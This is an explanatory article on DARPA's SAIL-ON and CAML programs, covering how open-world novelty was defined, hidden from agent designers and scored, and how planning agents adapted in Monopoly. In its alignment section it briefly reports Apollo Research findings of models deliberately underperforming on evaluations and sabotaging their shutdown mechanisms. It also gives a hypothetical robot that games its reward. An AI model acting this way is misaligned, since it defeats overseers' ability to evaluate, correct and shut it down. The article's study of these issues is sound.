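# DARPA's SAIL-ON and Competency-Aware Machine Learning programs and what they offer AI alignment

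## What the two programs set out to do

SAIL-ON and CAML were artificial intelligence research programs that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched in early 2019 and has since ended. SAIL-ON, short for Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty, funded agents that notice unforeseen changes in their surroundings and adapt to them on the spot. CAML, short for Competency-Aware Machine Learning, funded systems that estimate how well they will do a task and tell the people who rely on them. Both programs addressed the same problem, which is that a machine learning system can perform very well under the conditions it learned in and poorly outside them, with nothing to warn its user when it leaves those conditions.

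DARPA is the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. It had $3.8 billion to spend in fiscal 2022 and requested $4.1 billion for 2023, including $412 million for AI, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022). It pays others to do the research. A program manager picks a problem and publishes a call for proposals, known as a broad agency announcement. Companies and universities bid, and several teams win contracts to try different approaches to the same problem. The work runs in phases with tests along the way, and DARPA often funds later phases only if it has the money and the team has made progress. SAIL-ON and CAML both date from the first months of "AI Next", a campaign of more than $2 billion that began in September 2018. DARPA's director told the Senate in 2022 that the campaign aimed for a "third wave" of AI that adapts to context,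 after the waves of hand-written rules and statistical learning.

### Some terms, with a delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels across a university campus is an agent, meaning a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. At any moment it is in some state, which includes its position, its battery charge and whether the path ahead is clear. It takes an action, such as rolling forward or waiting, then ends up in a new state and receives a reward, a number its designers chose. The reward might be +10 for delivering a parcel, −1 for each minute on the way and −100 for a collision. A Markov decision process models this mathematically with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

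The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Its designers want the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They rarely write such a policy by hand. In training, the robot (or a simulated copy, which is cheaper and breaks nothing) makes many thousands of trips, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters of a neural network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The resulting policy can work well, but engineers cannot tell what such a system will do by inspecting its code, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out (CNAS, 2026).

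Some agents also have a world model, which predicts the result of each action. A robot can use this model to compare routes before it moves, and to check its predictions against what happens. If the model predicts that a burst of motor power will carry the robot one meter and it moves half a meter, either a wheel is slipping or the model is wrong.

Suppose the robot trained all summer and then it snows. White ground hides the curbs and the wheels slip, so the states look different and the same actions lead to different places. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system trained on and those it meets in use. Shifts can be mild, and designers can prepare for many of them by training on more varied data. It is harder to prepare for an open world, a setting where things can happen that neither the training nor the designers covered. The university might turn the main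 path into a market, or students might start picking the robot up and carrying it off as a joke. DARPA calls such situations novelty and defines a situation as novel if it violates an assumption, stated or not, about agents, the environment or their interactions. Students carrying off the robot would violate an assumption that the designers probably never wrote down, while a wetter October than usual would only shift the distribution.

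Competence (DARPA writes "competency") is how well a system can do a given task under given conditions, measured against a stated standard. A delivery robot might deliver 95% of its parcels on time when the paths are dry but only 60% in snow. Its competence depends on the conditions, so a dispatcher who knows only the average could badly overestimate how many parcels will arrive on time on a snowy day.

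### SAIL-ON

Ted Senator, SAIL-ON's program manager, explained the idea with chess. In DARPA's February 14 announcement, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), he asked what a chess program would do if the board grew in the middle of a game, if rooks began to move like bishops, or if the goal became capturing all the opponent's pawns. An AI system would first have to recognize that the world had changed, then characterize the change, adapt its response and update its model of the world. The program's researchers came to use the terms detection, characterization and accommodation.

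Self-driving cars cope with rare events because companies have recorded tens of millions of miles of driving, mostly on roads with known rules. Senator's military argument was that collecting similar data would be impractical for vehicles that travel off-road in hostile country, and even more so for autonomous systems in the air and at sea. An adversary also has good reason to act in ways the data do not cover.

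DARPA's formal call, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), followed on March 15 and reviewed older methods that had fallen short. Expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules, were brittle and cost too much to update as the world changed. Transfer learning, which carries skills from one task to another, happens before a system goes into use and needs careful engineering. AlphaGo Zero and Libratus, which play Go and poker, could generate unlimited practice because the rules of their games never changed. DARPA also criticized researchers for usually testing their systems on surprises they had invented themselves.

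That last criticism shaped the program, which DARPA split into three technical areas. Teams in the first built novelty generators, software that inserts unannounced changes into a test domain such as a board game or simulator. Each team worked on one domain, and together they maintained a hierarchy of types of novelty. Other teams built the agents and had to enter them in several domains, so that nobody could win by tailoring a system to one game. A government team handled the remaining area, evaluation and transition. It would test the agents independently and then try them on a military application that DARPA chose.

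The schedule allowed 18 months for a first phase and 12 months for each of two optional ones. DARPA told bidders to assume a start on October 1, 2019, which puts the end of the 42 months in spring 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), which Senator co-wrote, reports that the program ran from 2019 to 2023 with ten agent teams and six evaluation teams. It also describes a firewall between the evaluators and the agent designers, which kept the designers from knowing the novelties their agents would face. The test domains included the video games Angry Birds and Minecraft, the board game Monopoly, and image and human activity recognition. By the end, each agent had to cope with every type of novelty in three domains and in a separate military-relevant one.

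Holder and colleagues require an open-world AI agent to adapt on its own, in real time and with little experience of the new conditions. When a car company gathers data from its fleet, retrains its model and ships an update, the developers are doing the adapting, so this doesn't qualify. The delivery robot would have to find a way around the market this afternoon, without waiting for a software update.

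### CAML

CAML came out of the same DARPA office, the Defense Sciences Office, a few weeks earlier. Its starting point was trust between people and machines. In the January 31 announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), program manager Jiangying Zhou said that commanders need to know when to let a machine work alone, when to supervise it and which machine to send, and that the systems of the day could not help them decide. Her example was a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One reports that it tells people from objects with 90% accuracy in these conditions and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other reports 99%, from fewer than 100 attempts.

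If the 99% comes from those attempts alone, it reflects a single mistake, and one more would double the measured error rate. The 90% is lower, but the rider can rely on it more. A useful report therefore has to give both the expected performance and how much experience that estimate is based on.

DARPA issued the call on February 19, 2019, and gave a further military reason in it. Users had to depend on testing beforehand to predict what a machine could do, and the complexity of learning systems and of their surroundings had made this unrealistic. The result was poor "economy of force": people spent their time mediating the actions of machines that were supposed to free them for other work. The text, which StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* preserves in an archive of government plans, divides the work into four technical areas:

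- Self-knowledge of experiences: the system discovers which conditions it has operated in and keeps a memory of them. The delivery robot would record that it has made 4,000 trips on dry paths and 30 in snow.
- Task strategies: the system analyzes its own behavior and condenses it into general patterns, along with the conditions that control them. DARPA's example was a rule for a self-driving car, "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly."
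- Competency statements: the system combines its experience and strategies into a report, readable by people, of how it will go about a task and how well it expects to do.
- Capability demonstrations: the teams show the finished systems on military platforms.

According to Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019), the plan was to spend three years on research in the first three areas and another year on demonstrations. Four companies won the prime contracts in September and October 2019: SRI International ($4.7 million), Raytheon BBN Technologies ($6 million), Teledyne Scientific & Imaging ($5.4 million) and BAE Systems ($4.9 million).

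For CAML, DARPA did not want solutions handcrafted for one application, and it ruled out new machine learning platforms. It would score whether the machine's statement of its competence was accurate, not how people perceived that competence. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program* reproduces this condition from the call. The condition made the program measurable but left aside whether an operator under pressure would read an accurate statement correctly, or at all.

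SAIL-ON aimed to build agents that adapt to novel situations, while CAML aimed to build agents that tell people how well they expect to perform. When it snows, a SAIL-ON robot would notice its wheels slipping and learn to brake earlier. A CAML robot would tell the dispatcher before it leaves that it will probably be late, so the dispatcher could send a van. Adaptation matters most when the agent has nobody to ask, whereas a forecast is useful only if someone has the time and means to act on it. Combining the two is difficult because an agent that adapts changes its own competence, which makes its earlier forecasts outdated, and because forecasts based on past experience are weakest in the novel situations SAIL-ON targeted.

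### Where alignment comes in

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend. CNAS distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability, in that a misaligned system has learned to optimize for something other than the intended objective. A delivery robot that gets stuck in snow is unreliable, but one that has learned to throw parcels at doors, because it is rewarded as soon as a door camera sees a parcel, is misaligned, even if it throws them skillfully. Alignment researchers study how to specify goals, how to find out what a trained model is actually pursuing, and how people can supervise and correct systems that may come to outperform them. Some, such as Apollo Research, test models for deception. Apollo uses "scheming" for a model that pursues misaligned goals while hiding its true capabilities or objectives, and reports that models under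 evaluation have deliberately underperformed and sabotaged the mechanism for shutting them down. SAIL-ON and CAML are relevant to alignment because they address how a system behaves in conditions nobody planned for and whether it describes itself accurately, though DARPA framed both programs in terms of performance and trust.

### How the programs ended and what DARPA did next

SAIL-ON closed with a final round of evaluations, and a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* collected some of its work in 2025. CAML's end date is less clear. DARPA's *CAML* page lists the program as complete but gives no end date or results. DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), from the Pentagon's test office, still described the program in the present tense on March 31, 2023, under a new lead, Lael Rudd. Four years from the autumn 2019 contracts would be autumn 2023. At least one small part ended earlier, a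 $135,030 project at an Arizona public university that ran from January 2021 to November 2022, according to Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project*.

DARPA has since started several programs on related problems. The most similar is Learning Introspective Control (LINC), announced in August 2021 for vehicles, ships and robots that suffer damage or modification their designers did not foresee (DARPA 2021). A LINC system continually compares how the vehicle behaves with a learned model of how it should behave. If the difference threatens stability, the system switches to a new control law and tells the operator, according to DARPA's *LINC* page. LINC thus roughly combines detecting a change, accommodating it and reporting it to a human, but its problem is much narrower than SAIL-ON's because only the vehicle's handling is in doubt. This narrowness seems to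 have helped. In boat tests by Aurora Flight Sciences and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recovery time fell by 34% when the AI assisted the operator and by 61% when it guided the boat, compared with manual control. Time in the safe operating zone rose from 63% to 82% and 94% respectively, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI Control on USVs*.

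AI Quantified (AIQ), which DARPA (2024) announced in May 2024, addresses the same question as CAML by a different method. CAML had a system estimate its competence from its own experience, whereas AIQ looks for mathematics that would guarantee when a capability will appear and when it will not, including under conditions that no test covered. AIQ was still under way in December 2025, when Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract for the program's test and evaluation work.

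Two other programs seek assurance by combining machine learning with explicit reasoning. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) came from a different office than SAIL-ON and CAML. Grosof (2026) presented the other program, which came from the same office as SAIL-ON and CAML, in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*. DARPA (2026) set CLARA's start for June 22, 2026.

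The program most directly relevant to alignment is AI Forge, a joint effort with two government bodies, the US National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), appeared in June and treats failures of intent as a distinct problem. One such failure is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. One of the agenda's 15 challenges is to build models that recognize the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. The agenda covers both self-assessment, as CAML did, and changed conditions, as SAIL-ON did, although it mentions neither program. Matthew Marge, the program manager, offered universities projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. His letter circulated among alignment researchers as *Announcing the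 next phase of AI Forge*, with a preface calling the effort a crucial step toward getting alignment research into military use.

In late August 2026, GovSignals, which hosts the program's website, counted 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The agenda for a second cycle, which was on GovSignals by November, includes a challenge to verify that people can still steer an AI system "as Objectives and Conditions Change".

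## How SAIL-ON defined, hid and scored novelty

SAIL-ON's evaluators had to test agents on situations that the agents' designers had not foreseen. In much earlier research, the same people devised the test situations and built the agents. A researcher who knows that gravity will double halfway through a test can hardly avoid building an agent that copes with doubled gravity, so the agent's score reflects the researcher's foresight as much as the agent's ability to adapt. Holder and colleagues argue that such experiments misrepresent what agents can do in an open world and often lead to over-engineered systems that fail in real use.

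### Keeping the surprise from the designers

SAIL-ON's firewall between evaluation and agent teams hid the novelties and the schemes that generated them. An agent team could train its system on the normal version of a game and knew the software interface for receiving observations and returning actions, but it did not know what would change. In its 2019 call, DARPA had asked for generators whose output neither the agents nor their designers could easily predict, and it preferred software that composes new situations to software that picks them from a long prepared list.

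Testing in several domains closed another loophole, since even behind the firewall a team could have anticipated many of the ways a single game might change. In an interactive domain such as Monopoly, the agent can try actions and see what follows. In a perceptual domain such as image recognition, it only labels what it receives, so it needs someone to tell it whether its labels were right.

The firewall hid the specific novelties from the agent teams but not the types to expect, because DARPA had the evaluation and agent teams maintain the list of novelty types together. Agent teams could also build practice novelties, which DARPA encouraged them to share. They therefore knew more about what their agents might face than the designers of a robot that meets something unforeseen after deployment. Holder and colleagues concede that hiding the novelties makes it difficult for peer reviewers to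 verify the results, though they consider the separation essential.

### Eight types of novelty

By the end of the program, the teams had settled on eight types of novelty in three groups. Holder and colleagues illustrate each type with a change to chess.

| Group | Type | What is new | Chess example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single entities | Objects | Things that have no goals | The board has more columns |
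| | Agents | Other actors that do have goals | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| | Actions | The behavior of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Multiple entities | Relations | Static relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| | Interactions | What happens when things affect one another | Capturing an opponent's piece removes the agent's piece too |
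| Complex phenomena | Environment | Conditions that do not depend on any particular entity | All pieces shift forward one square every three turns |
| | Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
| | Events | Series of changes that do not each follow directly from somebody's action | Captured pieces reenter the game after a delay |

Within each type, the novelty can be a new class of thing, a new attribute of a familiar thing or a new way of representing it. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from Angry Birds, a video game in which players catapult birds at pigs sheltering behind blocks. A pig that floats in the air is a new class of object. Stone blocks have a new attribute if one of their physical properties changes, so that the same shot has a different result. Drawing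 the whole scene differently changes only the representation.

The teams called this list the novelty hierarchy because DARPA's first draft had numbered levels, but the final types have no required order. The types themselves also changed. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a version whose sixth type was "rules", meaning global constraints on all entities, where the final version has "environment".

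Some of the types are hard to tell apart. In chess, for example, a new opening makes the opponent a novel agent, while slower play is a novel action. In its guidance to the evaluation teams, the program distinguished agents from objects by their goal-oriented behavior, and added, "People will disagree on what goal-oriented means, that is fine." Random exploration could count as a goal, but the swing of a pendulum did not count as an action. The program intended the types to be mutually exclusive, but different groups applied the definitions differently.

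The hierarchy sorts changes by the part of the world they affect, not by whether they make the task harder. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) adds that dimension, using a simple grid world where an agent has to fetch a key to get through a door. If the door suddenly needs two keys, the best solution becomes longer, and the change is a barrier novelty. If the door no longer needs a key, the best solution becomes shorter, and the change is a shortcut. If it needs a different key, the best solution stays the same length, and the change is a delta. Shortcuts are easy to overlook, because an agent that does not explore will still reach the goal by fetching a key it no longer needs.

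### Novel to whom?

DARPA's definition of novelty as a violated assumption does not specify whose assumptions count. If students carried off one delivery robot many times during its training but never touched another, being carried off would be routine for the first robot and new for the second. Two DARPA-funded groups built formal theories on opposite answers to that question.

For Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, novelty is relative to an agent's experience. Let E be the record of all the world states an agent has been through, whether or not it remembers them. A function D measures how dissimilar two states are for the purposes of the task, and a threshold δ sets how much difference is still acceptable. A new state w′ is a world novelty if

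min D(w, w′) > δ, taking the minimum over all w in E.

A state of the world is novel when even the closest match in the agent's past is too different from it. An observation novelty is sensor data that meets the same condition. An agent novelty is a state that the agent flags as new or cannot match to anything it knows.

The three can occur separately, and Boult and colleagues name the combinations. If workers dig a trench behind a building, out of range of the delivery robot's cameras, the trench is an imperceptible novelty, and the robot cannot react to it directly. Dirt on the lens that makes a familiar path look strange is a faux novelty. If the robot mistakes the market stalls for parked cars, the market is an ignored novelty. If its usual way around parked cars happens to get it past the stalls without delay, the market is also a managed novelty, meaning that the robot's regret is close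 to zero. Regret is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best available action.

They tried the theory on CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on it upright. The simulated world has settings such as gravity, pole length and the force of a push. The agent sees only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. To measure how dissimilar two versions of this world were, they started both from the same observed state, applied the same push and compared where the cart and pole went next.

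Then they had a near-optimal agent that plans one step ahead keep planning with the old settings after the world changed. To their surprise, reasonable changes in gravity or pole length did not hurt its performance at all, presumably because the right direction to push stayed the same. A steady sideways force on the cart, like a wind, did hurt it, and stronger forces hurt it more. A measurable change in the world can therefore be irrelevant to the task, and then it is unclear how much credit an agent deserves for noticing it. Boult and colleagues warn evaluators about a related problem they call nuisance novelty, where the regret calculated from the full state of the world differs from the regret calculated from the observations. Evaluators should avoid such cases or at least account for them in the metrics.

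Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) object in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* that, under an agent-relative definition, two agents can face the "same" novelty only if their past experiences are identical. They instead define novelty as the difference between two environments, whichever agent is inside. They describe an environment in a formal language, T-SAL, as a set of dynamics and a scenario generator. The dynamics specify the objects, actions, events and continuous processes and what each does. The scenario generator draws the starting situation from probability distributions and includes a formula for the agent's performance. R-transformations edit the dynamics, and the paper defines 30 of them, such as adding an action, removing a precondition or changing the probability of an event. T-transformations edit the scenario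 generator. For the delivery robot, snow that makes the wheels slip is an R-transformation, and a new mix of destinations is a T-transformation.

Once a change is written in this form, a computer can check which of the eight types it belongs to. A new kind of object counts as an object novelty only if it plays a part in an action, event or process or in the performance formula, so a purely decorative addition does not qualify. To count as a goal novelty, a change must replace the performance formula. That formula applies to the agent under test, whereas the program's informal definition mainly covers the goals of other agents. This difference matters for alignment because coping with an opponent's new goal is different from acquiring a new goal oneself.

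Neither theory is sufficient alone. SAIL-ON's evaluators needed something like T-SAL because they had to put every agent through the same change. But T-SAL cannot express a change in what the agent is able to observe, such as the loss of a GPS signal, which Boult and colleagues' framework handles easily. Molineaux and colleagues also acknowledge that how a designer describes an environment can affect how a change is classified. Boult and colleagues object more fundamentally to any theory that generates novelties. A set of worlds plus a list of permitted transformations is itself a closed world, however large, so no generator can produce everything that an open world might contain. This limit applies to SAIL-ON's generators and to any other test prepared in advance. Good scores are therefore weak evidence about how an agent will handle unforeseen events, but bad scores are still informative,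 because an agent that cannot cope with an edited board game is unlikely to do better in the field.

### One trial, step by step

Pinto and colleagues set out the protocol for a trial, and Holder and colleagues attribute the same design to SAIL-ON. An instance is one unit of the task, such as a game, a level or an image.

1. The SAIL-ON agent trains on the normal version of the domain. So does the baseline agent, a strong system with no means of handling novelty.
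2. The trial opens with normal instances. The agent gets one attempt at each, in a fixed order, and does not know how many there will be.
3. At some point the evaluators switch the novelty on without telling the agent. It stays on for the rest of the trial.
4. After every instance the evaluators record how well the agent did, along with its own estimate of the probability that the world has changed. If the estimate exceeds a threshold that the agent has reported, the evaluators count it as a detection.
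5. When the trial ends, the evaluators reset the agent to its initial state, which erases whatever it has learned, and begin another trial with the switch at a different point.

The change is permanent, whereas in outlier detection a few odd data points appear in a world that stays the same. Pinto and colleagues compare the change to a new piece of furniture in a household robot's home, which arrives suddenly and then stays. Resetting the agent keeps the test fair, since otherwise the agent would already know the novelty by its second trial.

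Such experiments are large because they require many repeated trials. In their demonstration with Angry Birds, Pinto and colleagues used 18 novelties and 50 trials for each. Each trial had 10 to 20 normal levels followed by 100 changed ones, for a total of roughly 100,000 levels per agent. The protocol assumes that agents, unlike a robot in the street, know that a change occurs only once in a trial, so an agent that has reported a change can keep reporting it until the trial ends.

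### The eight scores

Ordinary accuracy, the share of instances that the agent labels correctly as normal or changed, is a poor measure of detection here. In Pinto and colleagues' demonstration, one agent failed to detect a certain novelty correctly in any of its 50 trials, raising the alarm too early in 10% of them and never in the rest. It still had an accuracy of 0.16, because it got credit for normal levels that it had not flagged and for changed levels that followed a premature alarm. Another agent, facing a different novelty, detected the change correctly in 54% of trials but had an accuracy of only 0.14, because it needed about 53 levels on average to detect it and accuracy heavily penalizes delay. In a third case the accuracy was 0.93, even though the agent had raised a false alarm in 16% of trials.

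SAIL-ON therefore scored whole trials. A trial counts as correctly detected if the agent raises an alarm after the change and not before it. The three scores based on this are the fraction of correctly detected trials (CDT), the fraction of trials with at least one false alarm (FP), and the number of changed instances that pass before the agent detects the change (FN-CDT).

The other five scores measure adaptation, and they all compare the agent with the baseline. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) is the agent's performance after the change divided by the baseline's performance before it:

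NRP = P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before)

Performance task improvement (PTI) is the agent's share of what the two of them achieve after the change:

PTI = P(agent, after) / [P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after)]

P can be any measure that suits the domain, such as the fraction of games won or of images labelled correctly.

In an invented example, the baseline wins 60% of its games before the change and 30% after it, while the agent wins 45% after it. The agent's NRP is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, meaning its win rate after the change is three quarters of the baseline's win rate before it. Its PTI is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. An agent that only matched the baseline after the change would score 0.5 on both measures.

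Suppose also that each trial has 100 games after the change, that the agent wins 30% of the first ten and 54% of the last ten, and that the baseline stays at 30%. Over 100 trials, the agent raises a false alarm in 5, never raises an alarm in 15 and detects the change correctly in 80. In half of those 80 it raises the alarm after 4 changed games, and in the other half after 10. Its eight scores are as follows.

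| Score | What it measures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Fraction of trials correctly detected | 0.80 |
| FP | Fraction of trials with a false alarm | 0.05 |
| FN-CDT | Average number of changed instances before detection, in correctly detected trials only | 7 |
| ONRP | NRP over all instances after the change | 0.75 |
| INRP | NRP over the first 10% of them | 0.50 |
| OPTI | PTI over all instances after the change | 0.60 |
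| IPTI | PTI over the first 10% of them | 0.50 |
| APTI | PTI over the last 10% of them | 0.64 |

The rise from an IPTI of 0.50 to an APTI of 0.64 indicates learning. The agent at first performs only as well as the baseline, and by the end it performs much better.

A single score from this list can mislead. FN-CDT, for example, ignores trials in which detection failed, so an agent that spots only the most obvious changes can look very fast. Pinto and colleagues generally prefer a slow agent that detects most changes to a fast one that detects few, because the slow one has more room to improve.

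NRP depends on how the novelty changes the game. Pinto and colleagues distinguish hazards, which lower the best performance anyone can reach, from bonuses, which raise it. If the opponents start playing badly and the agent and the baseline both win 80% of their games, the agent's NRP is 1.33 even though it may not have adapted at all. PTI corrects for this and is 0.5 here. But PTI can be high for an agent that is doing badly if the baseline has collapsed. If the baseline wins 1% of games after the change and the agent wins 4%, the PTI is 0.8 and the NRP is 0.07, so the PTI alone would make it look as if the agent had recovered.

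An agent can also get a high PTI without adapting if it was already better than the baseline before the change. Suppose the agent's win rate falls from 80% to 60% after the change, while the baseline's falls from 60% to 45%. Both have lost a quarter of their win rate and neither has adapted, yet the agent's PTI is 0.57 and its NRP is a perfect 1.0. Equal IPTI and APTI would be a sign of this, but they would also be equal if the agent had adapted immediately. Pinto and colleagues proposed a more direct check, a score that compares the agent's early and late performance after the change, but it is not among the final eight metrics.

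The formulas also changed between papers, so their scores may not be directly comparable. In 2022, Pinto and colleagues defined NRP as the agent's later performance divided by the sum of that performance and the baseline's earlier performance. Under that definition, the agent in the example would score 0.43 instead of 0.75, and a full recovery would score 0.5 instead of 1.

None of the eight scores covers characterization, the ability to describe what has changed. Pinto and colleagues left it for future work, and in the program's final phase the agents had to report it separately, in a language they and the evaluators had agreed on. The scores also cannot show whether a change has altered what the agent is trying to do, unless this lowers the measured performance.

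### Trying to predict difficulty

DARPA's call also set the goal of developing a theory of novelty whose measures would correspond to how difficult a change is for AI systems. Without such a theory, nobody can say whether a PTI of 0.6 in Minecraft is a greater achievement than one of 0.7 in Monopoly.

Doctor and colleagues approached the problem through the complexity of the domain, which they distinguish from difficulty. Complexity describes the space of possibilities, whereas difficulty is the challenge that a particular novelty poses within that space. One of their examples is an underwater robot whose planning software was developed in a simulator, where every change in the sensor readings meant that something had really changed. At sea the readings fluctuate all the time, so the software would keep reporting discrepancies and making new plans, and the robot could freeze or drift off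 course. The ocean was too complex for the robot to carry out any significant task until engineers simplified the sensor data.

They divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists regardless of the agent, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's goals, plans, sensors and skills. They propose measuring it by dimensionality (the number of states, actions or features), sparsity (how rare successful paths are) and heterogeneity (how much situations differ). In *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), the group developed the scheme further and argued that either part alone gives a skewed picture.

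Difficulty is hard to infer from complexity. Adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex, because it now contains a new kind of object. But if the boulder blocks a dead end, the maze becomes easier to solve.

Difficulty also varies with the agent, as CartPole illustrates. Doctor and colleagues trained neural networks of different depths under one value of gravity, tested them under another and looked for the shallowest network that still kept the pole up. When gravity increased, only deeper networks did well. Yet the planning agent that Boult and colleagues tested handled similar changes well without any adaptation. So a change in gravity has no difficulty independent of the agent that one could look up in advance.

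Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, tried to avoid this by looking only at solutions, not agents. They ran 50 randomly playing agents on Angry Birds levels with and without a novelty and collected the winning sequences of shots. Their measure combines the number of winning sequences the novelty eliminates with the distance from each old solution to the nearest new one. A high value means that few of the old solutions still work. If the novelty creates additional ways to win, the value can fall below zero.

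Nikonova and colleagues used this measure to sort 12 novelties into easy, medium and hard, then ran agents built to handle novelty on more than 1,000 levels for each. The agents passed 39% of the levels in the easy group, 39% in the medium group and 22% in the hard group. On average, then, the measure separated the hard group from the others but barely separated easy from medium. It was less accurate for individual novelties. Two of the medium ones lowered the agents' pass rates by 19% and 17%, while two of the three hard ones lowered them by only 13% and 10%. Nikonova and colleagues count two novelties as misclassified and suspect that the cause was random sampling or the small number of levels.

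Predicting how hard a novelty is to notice may be easier. In another Angry Birds experiment, *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) calculated the difficulty of detection for 100 levels of each novelty type and tested the predictions on human players. For one type, every player noticed the novelty in the levels rated easy and nobody did in those rated hard. But people have similar eyesight and habits, while SAIL-ON's agents had far less in common with one another, so such predictions may be less reliable for them.

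The program ended without a settled measure of difficulty. Holder and colleagues conclude that no clear set of variables determines a task's difficulty beforehand, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities. During the program, the teams labelled novelties easy, medium or hard. A rise in average scores from one evaluation to the next could therefore mean that the agents had improved or that the novelties had become easier. Comparisons between agents that faced the same novelty in the same domain do not have this problem.

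## How planning agents noticed changed rules and adapted

An agent in an interactive domain can check its expectations against the result of every move. Several SAIL-ON teams built their agents around this. Such an agent starts with a world model of the normal game and then repeats a loop:

1. It uses the model to plan its next actions and to predict what will follow from them.
2. It acts.
3. It compares the result with the prediction.
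4. If the mismatch is too large or too persistent to be chance, it concludes that the world has changed.
5. It looks for a change to the model that would have predicted the result.
6. It plans again with the repaired model.

It is hard to decide when a mismatch between prediction and observation counts as novelty, because noisy sensors and random dice often make predictions slightly wrong even when nothing has changed. Lowering the threshold catches more real changes but also produces more false alarms.

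The loop also needs a model with parts the agent can change separately. A reinforcement learning agent usually stores what it has learned in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can identify a particular weight that represents gravity. In an explicit model, gravity is a single number that the agent can change while keeping everything else, so a few observations may be enough. Holder and colleagues note that reinforcement learning typically needs millions of iterations, far more than a SAIL-ON trial offers.

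### One changed rent, step by step

Suppose that, halfway through a trial of Monopoly, the evaluators triple the rents on Boardwalk and Park Place, the two dark blue properties. Boardwalk's basic rent is normally $50, but a player who lands there now pays $150. This rent doesn't depend on chance, so one payment proves that something has changed, but not what.

*An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2022) describes Coltrane, a Monopoly agent that keeps many explanations of a rule change at once. If Boardwalk's basic rent triples, Coltrane combines each group of properties that includes Boardwalk with each category of charge that includes basic rent. Perhaps only Boardwalk's basic rent has tripled, or all its rents, or all rents in the dark blue group, or every rent on the board. Later payments rule some of these out. If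 someone lands on Baltic Avenue and pays the usual $4, the explanation that covers the whole board is wrong. If someone then pays $105 on Park Place instead of $35, the change isn't confined to Boardwalk. Coltrane can't tell whether the rents for houses and hotels have also tripled until somebody builds there.

The agent has to keep playing in the meantime, and the repaired model changes what it should do. An average roll of two dice is 7, so a player lands on roughly one square in seven. With three opponents and five laps of the board, the owner of Park Place can expect about 3 × 5 × 1/7 ≈ 2 visits, which bring in about $75 at the old rent and about $225 at the new one. Park Place costs $350, so over five laps it used to earn back about a fifth of its price and now earns back almost two thirds. The agent should bid more for it, and should hold more cash if an opponent buys it first. If the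 agent had concluded from the first payment that every rent had tripled, it would have held too much cash to cover rents that had not changed.

### Feeding new numbers into a fixed formula

The simplest way to repair a model is to replace a number that has changed. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes a Monopoly agent that does this. The agent came first on most measures in an independent SAIL-ON evaluation.

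It barely plans at all. One roll, one card or one decision by a rival can wreck a plan within a round, and the evaluators allowed at most three hours per game, so the team did not think it feasible to simulate enough possible futures. The agent looks one move ahead and gives a value V to the situation s that each possible move would lead to:

V(s) = M_assets + R_s + R_l + M_monopoly

- M_assets is the value of the properties it owns and has not mortgaged.
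- R_s is the rent it expects to collect minus the rent it expects to pay over the next five turns, given where the players stand and the odds of the dice.
- R_l is the same difference over five laps, on the assumption that a player is equally likely to land on any property.
- M_monopoly is the rent it could charge on its most promising color group if it spent all the money it expects to have after five laps on completing the group and building there. The formula halves this figure for each property in the group that the agent still lacks, so with one property out of three it counts a quarter of the potential.

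The agent discards any move that would leave it too little cash to survive an unlucky card or the highest rent it could face in the next round. It then plays the best of the remaining moves.

The agent can adapt because rents, prices and dice probabilities are all variables in the formula. It keeps a list of expected values and checks them against the game. It reads some current values from the game state and infers others from events, such as how much it receives when it sells a property. When it finds a new value, it uses that value in the formula to choose its next move.

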